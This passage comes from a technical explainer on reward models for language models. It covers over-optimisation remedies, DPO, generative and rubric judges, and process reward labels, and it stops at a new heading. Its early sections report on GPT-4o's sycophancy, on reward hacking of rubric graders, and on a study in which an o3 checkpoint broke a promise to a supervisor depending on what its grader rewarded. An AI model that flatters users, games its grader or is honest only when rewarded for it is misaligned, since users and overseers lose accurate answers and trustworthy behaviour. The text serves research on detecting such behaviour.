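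OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often a useful sign of a bad answer, but people sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not publish an experiment isolating the new signal's effect.

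The tests before release missed the problem. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, as expected, because the model had been trained on users' approval, which was also the cause of the problem. Automated tests of behaviour also gave good results, but none of those used to decide on releases measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good user results, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added tests for flattery and said that behavioural problems can block a release even when the metrics look good.

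### Goblins in GPT-5

OpenAI traced the cause of the second case more precisely. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's responses 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation.

"Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. OpenAI compared responses to the same training problem with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal for the Nerdy style tended to score the responses containing these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

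OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But as mentions of the creatures increased in responses with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without it. OpenAI suspects that reusing the model's responses as training data then strengthened the habit. Rewarded responses contained goblins, some of the policy's responses became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next model learned from them. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4. Its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

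A KL penalty would do little against such a loop, because it measures distance from the fine-tuned model, which by the next round already overuses the creature words. OpenAI removed the faulty reward signal and filtered these words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these words in Codex, its coding tool.

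A single mention of a goblin in an answer is harmless, and no benchmark score fell. OpenAI found the cause by comparing rewarded responses with and without a particular feature, and developers can run the same check on any reward model. Nie and colleagues do something similar before problems appear, tracking length, formatting, emoji and stock phrases in chosen and rejected responses, and again after each stage of training.

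### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

In these cases, training reinforced particular habits that happened to score well. A policy might also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The grader can be a reward model, a set of software tests or any other automated process that scores the output. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a reward-seeking policy and a well-behaved one act alike, so researchers can't distinguish them with ordinary tests.

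In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, developed a method to separate them. The researchers make two copies of a model and fine-tune each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy's documents state that the grader rewards one programming style and that users prefer another. The second copy's documents swap the two styles. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, with prompts that don't mention these preferences.

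Suppose the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The grader gap is the difference, 50 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the user, and a negative gap means the opposite.

The researchers put the information into training rather than the prompt because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in a prompt as a test and respond accordingly. They state two opposing preferences because a model told only what the grader rewards might infer that users want the same thing. In early experiments without the opposing preference, the method failed to identify whom a model had learned to please.

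To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and that version's scores had still moved towards users compared with the original model. But the error means that a small gap in the grader's favour is, on its own, weak evidence that a model is trying to please the grader.

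They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during the run, though the growth was uncertain on some tasks. Gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

One task tests honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needs to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

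| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task | Documents: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. Before the document training, it had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the training made it more honest in one condition and hardly changed it in the other. A second task, involving falsified reports, showed a similar pattern.

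Training a model to cheat on tests also widened the gap. The average gap on one style feature rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, says the smaller rise is consistent with how weakly Kimi K2.5 had learned to cheat.

These results come from coding tasks and unreleased checkpoints, so they don't show how reward-seeking a finished chat assistant is. The method requires fine-tuning many copies of a model (36 for each o3 checkpoint). But a developer can apply it during training, before a high score on a safety test becomes hard to interpret.

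### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to stop training before true quality falls. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Coste and colleagues prevented over-optimisation of a single reward model with a KL penalty alone, but only when the penalty was strong enough to reduce performance noticeably.

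Stopping early also requires knowing where the peak is. The reward model's score can't be used to find it, since that score keeps rising. After version 12, Nie and colleagues set a limit on how often the reward model should score the new version above the old one. The rate had to be less than 65%, and ideally about 60%. The next three versions stayed within this limit, and engagement rose again. These numbers come from a handful of releases of one product, but any developer with records of past releases can look for a similar warning level.

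### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. Suppose one model mistakenly gives a response 6.0 and the other four give it 0.5, while all five give a better response 1.2. Averaging gives the first response 1.6, which ranks it above the better one. Taking the lowest score gives it 0.5, and subtracting half the variance from the mean gives it −0.8, so both of these conservative rules rank the better response higher.

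In best-of-N sampling, the conservative rules prevented any visible over-optimisation up to N = 12,500. They also improved final quality over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With PPO, they reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty removed it. That penalty was one-twentieth as strong as the one a single reward model needed. These results come from experiments with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model.

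Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and got less encouraging results. Ensembles beat single reward models, particularly when each member came from a separately pretrained model, but separate pretraining is expensive. Even with these ensembles, the policy still exploited errors that all the members shared, such as overrating wordy or formulaic answers, because members with the same error give similar scores. Bradley–Terry scores can also shift by a different constant for each model and prompt, so taking the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless unless training fixes that constant. They fixed it by pushing the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

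Averaging the weights of several reward models produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, but the evidence for this method is weaker. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested such a model, called WARM, and two other designs meant to resist exploitation. During PPO, the policy's biased responses became more common with all three, and the increase was much faster with WARM. All three had learned from the preference data to score biased responses higher, and averaging can't remove an error that all the averaged models share.

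### Correcting for length

Because length is easy to measure, developers can subtract its effect from the reward or balance it in the data. Before training the reward model, Nie and colleagues filter out pairs whose responses differ too much in length or number of emoji. This makes it harder for the model to learn to use these features as a shortcut, though they don't report how much the filter helps by itself.

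A correction applied during training doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In the experiments with direct training on preference pairs, penalising length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but quality still declined, possibly by more than without the penalty. The policy can still exploit other shortcuts. A length correction is useful if users complain about long answers, but it doesn't justify training for longer.

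### Fresh comparisons

New comparisons correct the reward model where the policy is currently exploiting it, which is the purpose of Anthropic's weekly refresh. Gao and colleagues calculated from their reinforcement learning curve that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by βd log k, where β is a constant in that curve. The calculation assumes that the curve's constants stay the same and that distances add up from round to round.

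*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of iterated RLHF with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Over-optimisation decreased as the reward models improved, and training them on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned policy was safest, because policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover. Iterated RLHF addresses the cause of over-optimisation more directly than the other remedies, but it requires new human labels every round.

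### A second reward model for evaluation

A developer can also train a second reward model and use it only to check the policy. Bai and colleagues did this by splitting their preference data in half. Eisenstein and colleagues recount that both models' scores rose during training, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. A developer can use this gap as a warning of over-optimisation without collecting new labels.

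The second model has to make different mistakes from the first. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The 25 models had almost identical accuracy on held-out pairs. But when one of them picked the best of several responses, models from the same pretraining run rated its choices much more favourably than models from other pretraining runs. Bai and colleagues' two models shared pretraining data, so the gap between their scores probably understated the over-optimisation. A second model from another model family is a better check, because one built on the same base as the first will tend to miss the same errors.

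Nie and colleagues' scalar and pairwise models both started from Llama 3.1 70B, so they are not fully independent. The clearest warning about version 12 came instead from comparing its results on user prompts with those on internal ones. Varying the prompts takes fewer resources than training another reward model, and a developer can do both. Neither method would have caught GPT-4o's flattery if every rater and every test had favoured agreeable answers, so someone still has to read the responses.

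## Direct optimisation, written judgements and rubrics as alternatives

A separate scalar reward model requires a training run, repeated testing and new comparisons whenever the policy drifts. Developers can instead train the policy directly on the comparisons, have a judge model write an assessment of each response, or grade responses against a list of criteria. The best choice depends mainly on how many comparisons they have and how many responses they need to score.

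### Direct preference optimization

The KL-penalised objective has a known best policy for any reward: π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned this formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. Substituting this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, and writing π for the policy in training, gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

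−log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected))).

The quantity β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the implicit reward. Under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward that fits the Bradley–Terry model, up to a constant for each prompt. Training needs only the comparisons, the policy and a frozen copy of the starting model, and it doesn't involve generating text.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the concrete answer to the career prompt by 2 and lowered that of the vague answer by 1. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, a gap of 0.3. The policy therefore predicts that about 57% of raters will prefer the concrete answer, and the loss, which is the negative natural log of that probability, is about 0.55. As with an ordinary reward model, pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get the most weight in the next step.

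The loss depends only on the gap, so changes of −1 and −4 would also give 0.55. The chosen answer would then be 37% as likely as before, and its lost probability would go to responses that no rater had seen. Developers should therefore track the chosen responses' log-probability as well as the loss.

### Where DPO matches a reward model and where it trails

The first results favoured DPO. In Rafailov and colleagues' tests on summarising Reddit posts, DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for PPO with a reward model. People who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's chose DPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

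DPO also earned more reward than PPO at the same KL divergence when the task was to write positive film reviews. It even beat a version of PPO that used the true reward, so its advantage can't be due entirely to a weak reward model, which is the explanation Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison on summaries and got the opposite result. They trained a DPO policy and a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting model. The current policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, this online version had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO. It also improved a policy that had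 already finished DPO, without new human labels.

The result is puzzling because the reward model learned from the same comparisons, so it couldn't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods reach the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They attribute the difference to a gap between generation and verification: recognising a good summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to do it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

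They tested this by removing the gap. With two-word summaries, which take little planning to write, the online version's lead shrank to about 1 point. The lead vanished when ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, replaced the preference labels. A model has to know the reference summary to score well on ROUGE-L, and if it knows the summary, it can write it out. Both results fit the explanation, but they come from one kind of task and mostly rely on GPT-4o's judgement.

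Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this account. They trained implicit and ordinary reward models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary one, but couldn't generate a single valid route. Learning to verify therefore doesn't require learning to generate. The result is also a warning to developers that a policy trained with DPO can pick the better of two answers almost perfectly and still be unable to write a correct one.

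Their alternative explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. They trained both kinds of model to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. The ordinary reward models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones ranked about 2% correctly. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the implicit reward the wrong way. Raising the probability of one way to say yes takes probability from other ways of saying it. An ordinary reward model avoids this because its linear head scores the network's hidden state, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The implicit models did as well as the ordinary ones or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics, so their weakness is specific to wording.

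Shi and colleagues analyse how DPO compares with training a separate reward model when the policy network, the reward model or both are too limited. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy network can't represent the best policy, using a separate reward model does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is limited, DPO has the advantage. If both are limited, either method can do better.

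They argue that DPO has the harder task when data is limited, because it must learn how each token affects the rest of the response, while a reward model learns one score for the whole response. In a two-token example where only k of d features affect the reward, the reward model's error after n comparisons shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, and DPO's in proportion to d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, DPO would need about 14 times as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. The reward model's rate assumes an estimator that would be impractical for large problems, but in a small experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an ordinary reward model also outperformed DPO as data became scarcer.

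DPO is therefore a sensible first choice for a developer who has plenty of comparisons between responses like the policy's own and wants a single round of improvement that uses little compute. A separate reward model is worth training when comparisons are scarce, when the developer has the compute to keep sampling from the policy, or when the product needs scores, as in best-of-N sampling. Both methods can use the same comparisons, so trying DPO first wastes little.

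### Generative reward models

A scalar head reduces the assessment of a response to one number. A generative reward model reads the prompt and one or more responses, writes a critique, and then scores each response or chooses between them. A developer can prompt a general model to do this or train a model specifically for it.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge trained by DeepSeek. The judge writes principles suited to the prompt, critiques each response against them and gives scores from 1 to 10. The researchers first sampled many judgements on existing preference data and discarded the wrong ones, along with items the model always got right. They fine-tuned the judge on the rest, then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 when it gave the highest score to the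 response labelled best in the data and −1 otherwise.

Because the judge writes something different each time, a developer can sample several judgements and add up the scores. Suppose three judgements give the concrete career answer 8, 7 and 8, and the vague one 7, 7 and 8. Two of the three are ties, but the concrete answer wins by 23 to 22. The researchers shuffled the responses between judgements so that their order wouldn't favour either. They also trained a second model to predict which judgements were correct, and counted only the half it rated highest.

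| Method, 27 billion parameters | Average of four benchmarks | Tasks with checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.6 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, most likely judgement | 69.9 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 71.0 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 72.8 | 63.2 |

The scalar model used the same base model and all the compatible training data. It remained clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even against 32 written judgements from DeepSeek-GRM. DeepSeek-GRM did better elsewhere, particularly on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, where it scored 69.0 to the scalar model's 57.9. Its most accurate version still relies on a scalar reward model to select the best judgements. Liu and colleagues left training a policy against DeepSeek-GRM to future work, so these figures don't show how reliable it remains under optimisation.

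Written judgements take more computing time than a scalar head, which generates no text. If each judgement takes 300 tokens, 32 of them take 9,600. That may be acceptable for evaluating a few thousand responses, but it is a serious drawback in a reinforcement learning run with millions.

### Writing a judgement only when needed

A reward model can save computation by writing critiques only for difficult pairs. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single 8-billion-parameter model to work in two modes. In the fast mode, the model reads both responses and immediately answers "A" or "B", and the probabilities of those two tokens show how confident it is. If these probabilities are close and other tokens also have noticeable probability, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, which makes the model reason in writing before it decides.

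The fast mode alone averaged 77.6 on three benchmarks, and the slow mode averaged 84.2. Combining them gave 84.3 with 22.5% fewer tokens than the slow mode. The saving was 39% on the easiest benchmark but 6% on the hardest, where the model was rarely confident. The fast mode takes as little compute as a scalar head, but like other pairwise models it can't score a single response without another to compare it with.

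A conventional scalar model from Skywork, built on the same base model, averaged 83.2, only about one point below the hybrid. But Wu and colleagues used 20,000 training examples, while Skywork used about 20 million. For a developer without a huge preference dataset, the smaller data requirement is a better reason to choose written judgements than the extra point of accuracy.

### Training judges on people's critiques

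A judge that guesses between two responses is right half the time, so rewarding correct verdicts also reinforces bad reasoning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared judges' critiques with the written reasons that NVIDIA's raters gave in HelpSteer3. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. These rates may be too high, because the method can count a sound objection as flawed if the raters didn't mention it.

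To reward better reasoning, the researchers had GPT-5 mini extract the main points from the judge's critique and the human one and measure how well they matched. A judge with the wrong verdict got 0. One with the right verdict got 1, plus a bonus if its critique was similar enough to the human one. The measure penalised both missing and irrelevant points, because rewarding coverage alone tended to cause reward hacking. On 49 hand-checked critiques, this comparison was right 86% of the time, while GPT-5 mini was right 49% of the time when asked directly whether a critique was sound.

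Two small judges trained this way became more accurate on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs than the same judges trained on verdicts alone. Few datasets include written reasons, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the reward for examples without them, and kept updating it as the judge changed. The resulting judge did about as well as one trained with human critiques throughout. A developer paying for comparisons should consider asking raters for a sentence of explanation, because their reasons are hard to recover later.

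### Rubric rewards

A rubric replaces the general question of which response is better with specific criteria, usually written for each prompt. Experts can write the criteria, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Models can also generate them in bulk, often from a reference answer. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is a weighted share of the total. Undesirable features have negative weights, and the response earns credit for avoiding them.

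Suppose the rubric for the career prompt gives 3 points for listing exactly five ideas, 5 for ideas the reader could start this week, and 2 for not inventing facts about the reader's job. A response with five ideas that are too vague to start this week, but no invented facts, earns 5 of the 10 points, a reward of 0.5. The points for each criterion show the developer what the response lacks, which a single score would not.

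The policy can exploit the grader or the rubric itself. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three stronger models then checked the grading. The researchers counted how many of the criteria that the grader newly marked as satisfied were rejected by all three checkers.

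On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, such as accepting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion or giving credit for a claim that the response only implied.

Using a stronger grader did not fix the rubric's shortcomings. After medical training with the strong grader, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

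Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the criteria was the cause. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% covered errors or unwanted content. It is easy to list facts that an answer should include but very hard to list every way it could go wrong, so the policy earned more reward by adding material. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a stock disclaimer satisfying a criterion that the response should tell the user to consult a healthcare provider. The evidence for this cause is a correlation from one training run per setting, and models were the only judges.

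*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar pattern across three runs per setting. The trained policy wrote four times as much as the original. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long but failed both of the physicians' criteria. But in dialogue and creative writing, judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy. So the damage isn't inevitable, and it seems worst where a reader needs a short, correct answer.

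Researchers have proposed fixes at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random selection of criteria at each step, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them in response to the policy's errors. Whichever fix a developer uses, the experiments above support giving substantial weight to errors and padding, and regularly having a different judge compare answers without seeing the rubric.

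### Choosing between the options

Most developers who plan to run reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks should still find a scalar reward model worth training, because it scores new responses with less compute than any alternative. Written judgements suit smaller volumes and criteria that change often, while rubrics suit fields where experts can specify what an answer needs. These methods also work well together. For example, a scalar model can score every response while a model that writes judgements checks a sample.

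| Option | Data needed | Cost per score | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Many comparisons, refreshed as the policy changes | One pass through the network | The policy exploits features such as length |
| DPO | Many comparisons, ideally of responses like the policy's own | No scoring of new responses in training; two passes to use the implicit reward | Learns wording instead of meaning; trails online training |
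| Generative reward model | None if prompted; thousands of comparisons if trained, ideally with written reasons | Often hundreds of tokens, multiplied by the number of judgements | Right verdict for the wrong reason; weaker on checkable answers |
| Fast and slow judge | About 20,000 comparisons in the 2026 example | One pass for easy pairs, a written judgement for hard ones | Saves little on hard material; can't score a single response |
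| Rubric | Criteria for each prompt, from experts or a model | One judge call covering all criteria | Long answers that meet the criteria but contain more errors |

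## Labelling reasoning steps and training a process reward model

The methods described so far score a complete response. If a long mathematical solution reaches the wrong answer, this score doesn't show where the reasoning failed. A process reward model scores each intermediate step, so it usually needs training labels for steps as well as for answers. The source of those labels affects what the scores mean.

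### Steps, step labels and the loss

A step is a part of a solution that the developer treats as one unit, usually a line or a paragraph. OpenAI trained a model to put each step on its own line, while Alibaba's Qwen team split solutions at blank lines. Other developers merge neighbouring steps or use the model's confidence to decide where to divide them, according to a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

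The step label y is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it isn't. At the end of each step, the reward model outputs a probability r that the step is correct, given the problem and everything written so far. Training minimises the cross-entropy, summed over the labelled steps:

−Σ [y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

Suppose a shop sells pens in packs of three at £2 a pack, and a customer buys 12 pens with a £10 note. The change should be £2. A model writes:

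1. Twelve pens make 4 packs.
2. Four packs cost £6.
3. The change is £10 − £6 = £4.

Step 1 is correct and step 2 is wrong. If the reward model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 of being correct, the loss on these two steps is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.7, or about 0.46. The label for step 3 is less obvious, because the step subtracts correctly from a wrong number.

This loss doesn't require pairs of responses. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, it also gives the scores an absolute meaning, so a developer can compare them across problems.

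### Outcome reward models and value functions

An outcome reward model learns to predict only whether a solution's final answer is correct. In the standard version that Lambert describes, training copies that correctness label onto every token of the solution and applies the cross-entropy loss at each token. Developers usually take the prediction at the last token as the solution's score.

In the pens example, every token gets a label of 0, including those in step 1, so predicting 0.9 at the end of step 1 gives a loss of −ln 0.1, or 2.30. Some other solutions that start the same way end correctly, and their tokens get labels of 1. If 90% of all solutions with that start end correctly, the best prediction at that point is 0.9. Partway through a solution, an outcome reward model therefore estimates how likely the model that wrote the training solutions is to reach a correct answer from there.

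A value function predicts the expected return, which is the average total reward from a given point onwards. If the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, this is also the chance of success. Lambert explains that an outcome reward model trains in advance on fixed labels, while a value function trains during reinforcement learning on text generated by the current policy. The algorithm uses the value function's predictions to determine whether a response did better than expected.

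The table shows the three targets for the pens solution, with invented figures for the value.

| After step | Step label | Outcome label | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Depends on the convention | 0 | 0 |

The value after step 2 is above zero because the policy sometimes corrects such a slip. A value can also be low after a sound step if the step begins an approach that the policy can't finish.

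### Human labels: PRM800K

OpenAI paid people to label individual steps in solutions to maths problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. Raters could label a step neutral, positive or negative. A neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. Raters saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method.

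Candidate raters had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. OpenAI then mixed more test questions into the work and removed raters whose work quality fell too far.

A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly showed raters solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. The model must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. The researchers retrained it between the ten rounds of collection. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

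In the test, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. The process reward model's top choice was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for a majority vote among the final answers. On recent school and contest exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the majority vote 61.3%.

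This comparison is hard to interpret because the two reward models had different training data. The outcome model learned from over ten times as many solutions, but they were random samples, while the process model's were selected to include more convincing mistakes. The researchers ran a controlled version with small models, using the large process reward model in place of human raters. Models trained on step labels outperformed those trained on outcome labels for the same solutions, at every data size. Outcome labels from the large model also gave better results than final-answer checks, which mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

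Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of step labels to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake, so learning that another solution is wrong adds little information, whereas a step label shows where the mistake is. An earlier study of grade-school problems found no difference in final accuracy between step and outcome labelling. Lightman and colleagues say scale explains this result, because in their own data a small amount of step labelling did about as well as a large amount of outcome labelling.

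### What correctness means after the first error

Step 3 of the pens solution is correct if "correct" means that it follows from the previous line, but not if it means that the solution is still on course. This question doesn't arise in PRM800K because raters stopped at the first negative step. Stopping there kept labelling costs down and made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, since both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake and the step labels add only its position.

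The Qwen team dropped all steps after the first error from its training data, while *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) labels every later step incorrect.

None of these conventions suits a model that notices its mistakes and goes back to fix them, as current reasoning models often do. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, have the reward model predict two probabilities for each step. The break probability is the chance that the step spoils a valid solution, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes a spoiled one. If v is the probability that the solution was valid before the step, the probability afterwards is

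v × (1 − break) + (1 − v) × repair.

Suppose v is 0.95 after step 1 of the pens solution, and step 2 has a break probability of 0.8 and a repair probability of 0.1. Then v falls to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.20. If the next step were "Wait, four packs cost £8, so the change is £2", with a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.9, v would rise to 0.91. Because the last value of v depends on all the earlier ones, final-answer labels can also train the intermediate predictions. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K and, for each solution with step labels, added three with outcome labels.

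ProcessBench, one of the main benchmarks, has 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to Olympiad level. For each solution, the reward model has to identify the first wrong step or conclude that there isn't one. Steps after the first error don't affect the score. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. A model that is right on 90% of correct solutions but only 30% of flawed ones scores 45, and one that marks every solution as correct scores 0.

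PRMBench tests for particular kinds of failure, and its standard score treats only the erroneous steps as incorrect. A reward model trained to reject every step after the first error would lose points for doing so. On PRMBench, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore measured only how often models found the first error. Labelling conventions also differ on missing justifications. ProcessBench counts one as an error only if it affects the solution's validity, while *LeanPRM*'s labels can penalise a true step that lacks adequate justification.

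### Labels from rollouts

Human marking is expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced it with sampling. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. The procedure needs only problems with known answers:

1. A model writes a solution, and the software splits it into steps.
2. For each step, a second model, the completer, receives the problem and the solution up to that step and writes several continuations.
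3. The software compares each continuation's final answer with the known one.
4. The soft label is the fraction of continuations that are right. The hard label is 1 if any continuation is right and 0 otherwise.

*Math-Shepherd* samples eight continuations per step. If three succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The cross-entropy loss works with either. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses the soft label as the target, so in this example the loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.375. *Math-Shepherd* uses hard labels for convenience, because a language model can then learn to output one of two special tokens without changing its architecture.

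Both kinds of label contain errors. If the completer succeeds 25% of the time after a sound step, all eight continuations fail with probability 0.75⁸, or 10%, and the step gets a hard label of 0. A wrong step gets a hard label of 1 if any continuation corrects the mistake. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, at least one of the eight succeeds 57% of the time. Soft labels reduce the error for wrong steps, because this step's label would average only 0.1. But a sound step gets the same average if the completer can finish the problem only 10% of the time. More continuations would not separate the two cases, because the method measures the completer's chance of success, as a value function does, rather than whether the step is correct.

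Another drawback is the amount of computation required. Labelling a 16-step solution with eight rollouts per step takes 128 rollouts. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, which searches for the first error by repeated halving. It tests the middle step, then searches the later half if the completer can still succeed from there and the earlier half if it can't. If each test gives the right result, four tests of eight rollouts each, or 32 rollouts in total, can find the first error in a 16-step solution with a wrong answer.

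The labels were still useful. Wang, Li and colleagues produced about 440,000 labelled solutions, trained a reward model on them and used it to choose between 256 solutions per problem. With solutions from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, it chose a correct solution for 44.5% of 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. With solutions from a stronger DeepSeek model, its lead over both was under two points (47.0% against 45.3% and 45.4%). On grade-school problems, it beat the outcome model by only 0.7 to 1.4 points. Reinforcement learning with the reward model also improved policies.

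### Labels from a judge model

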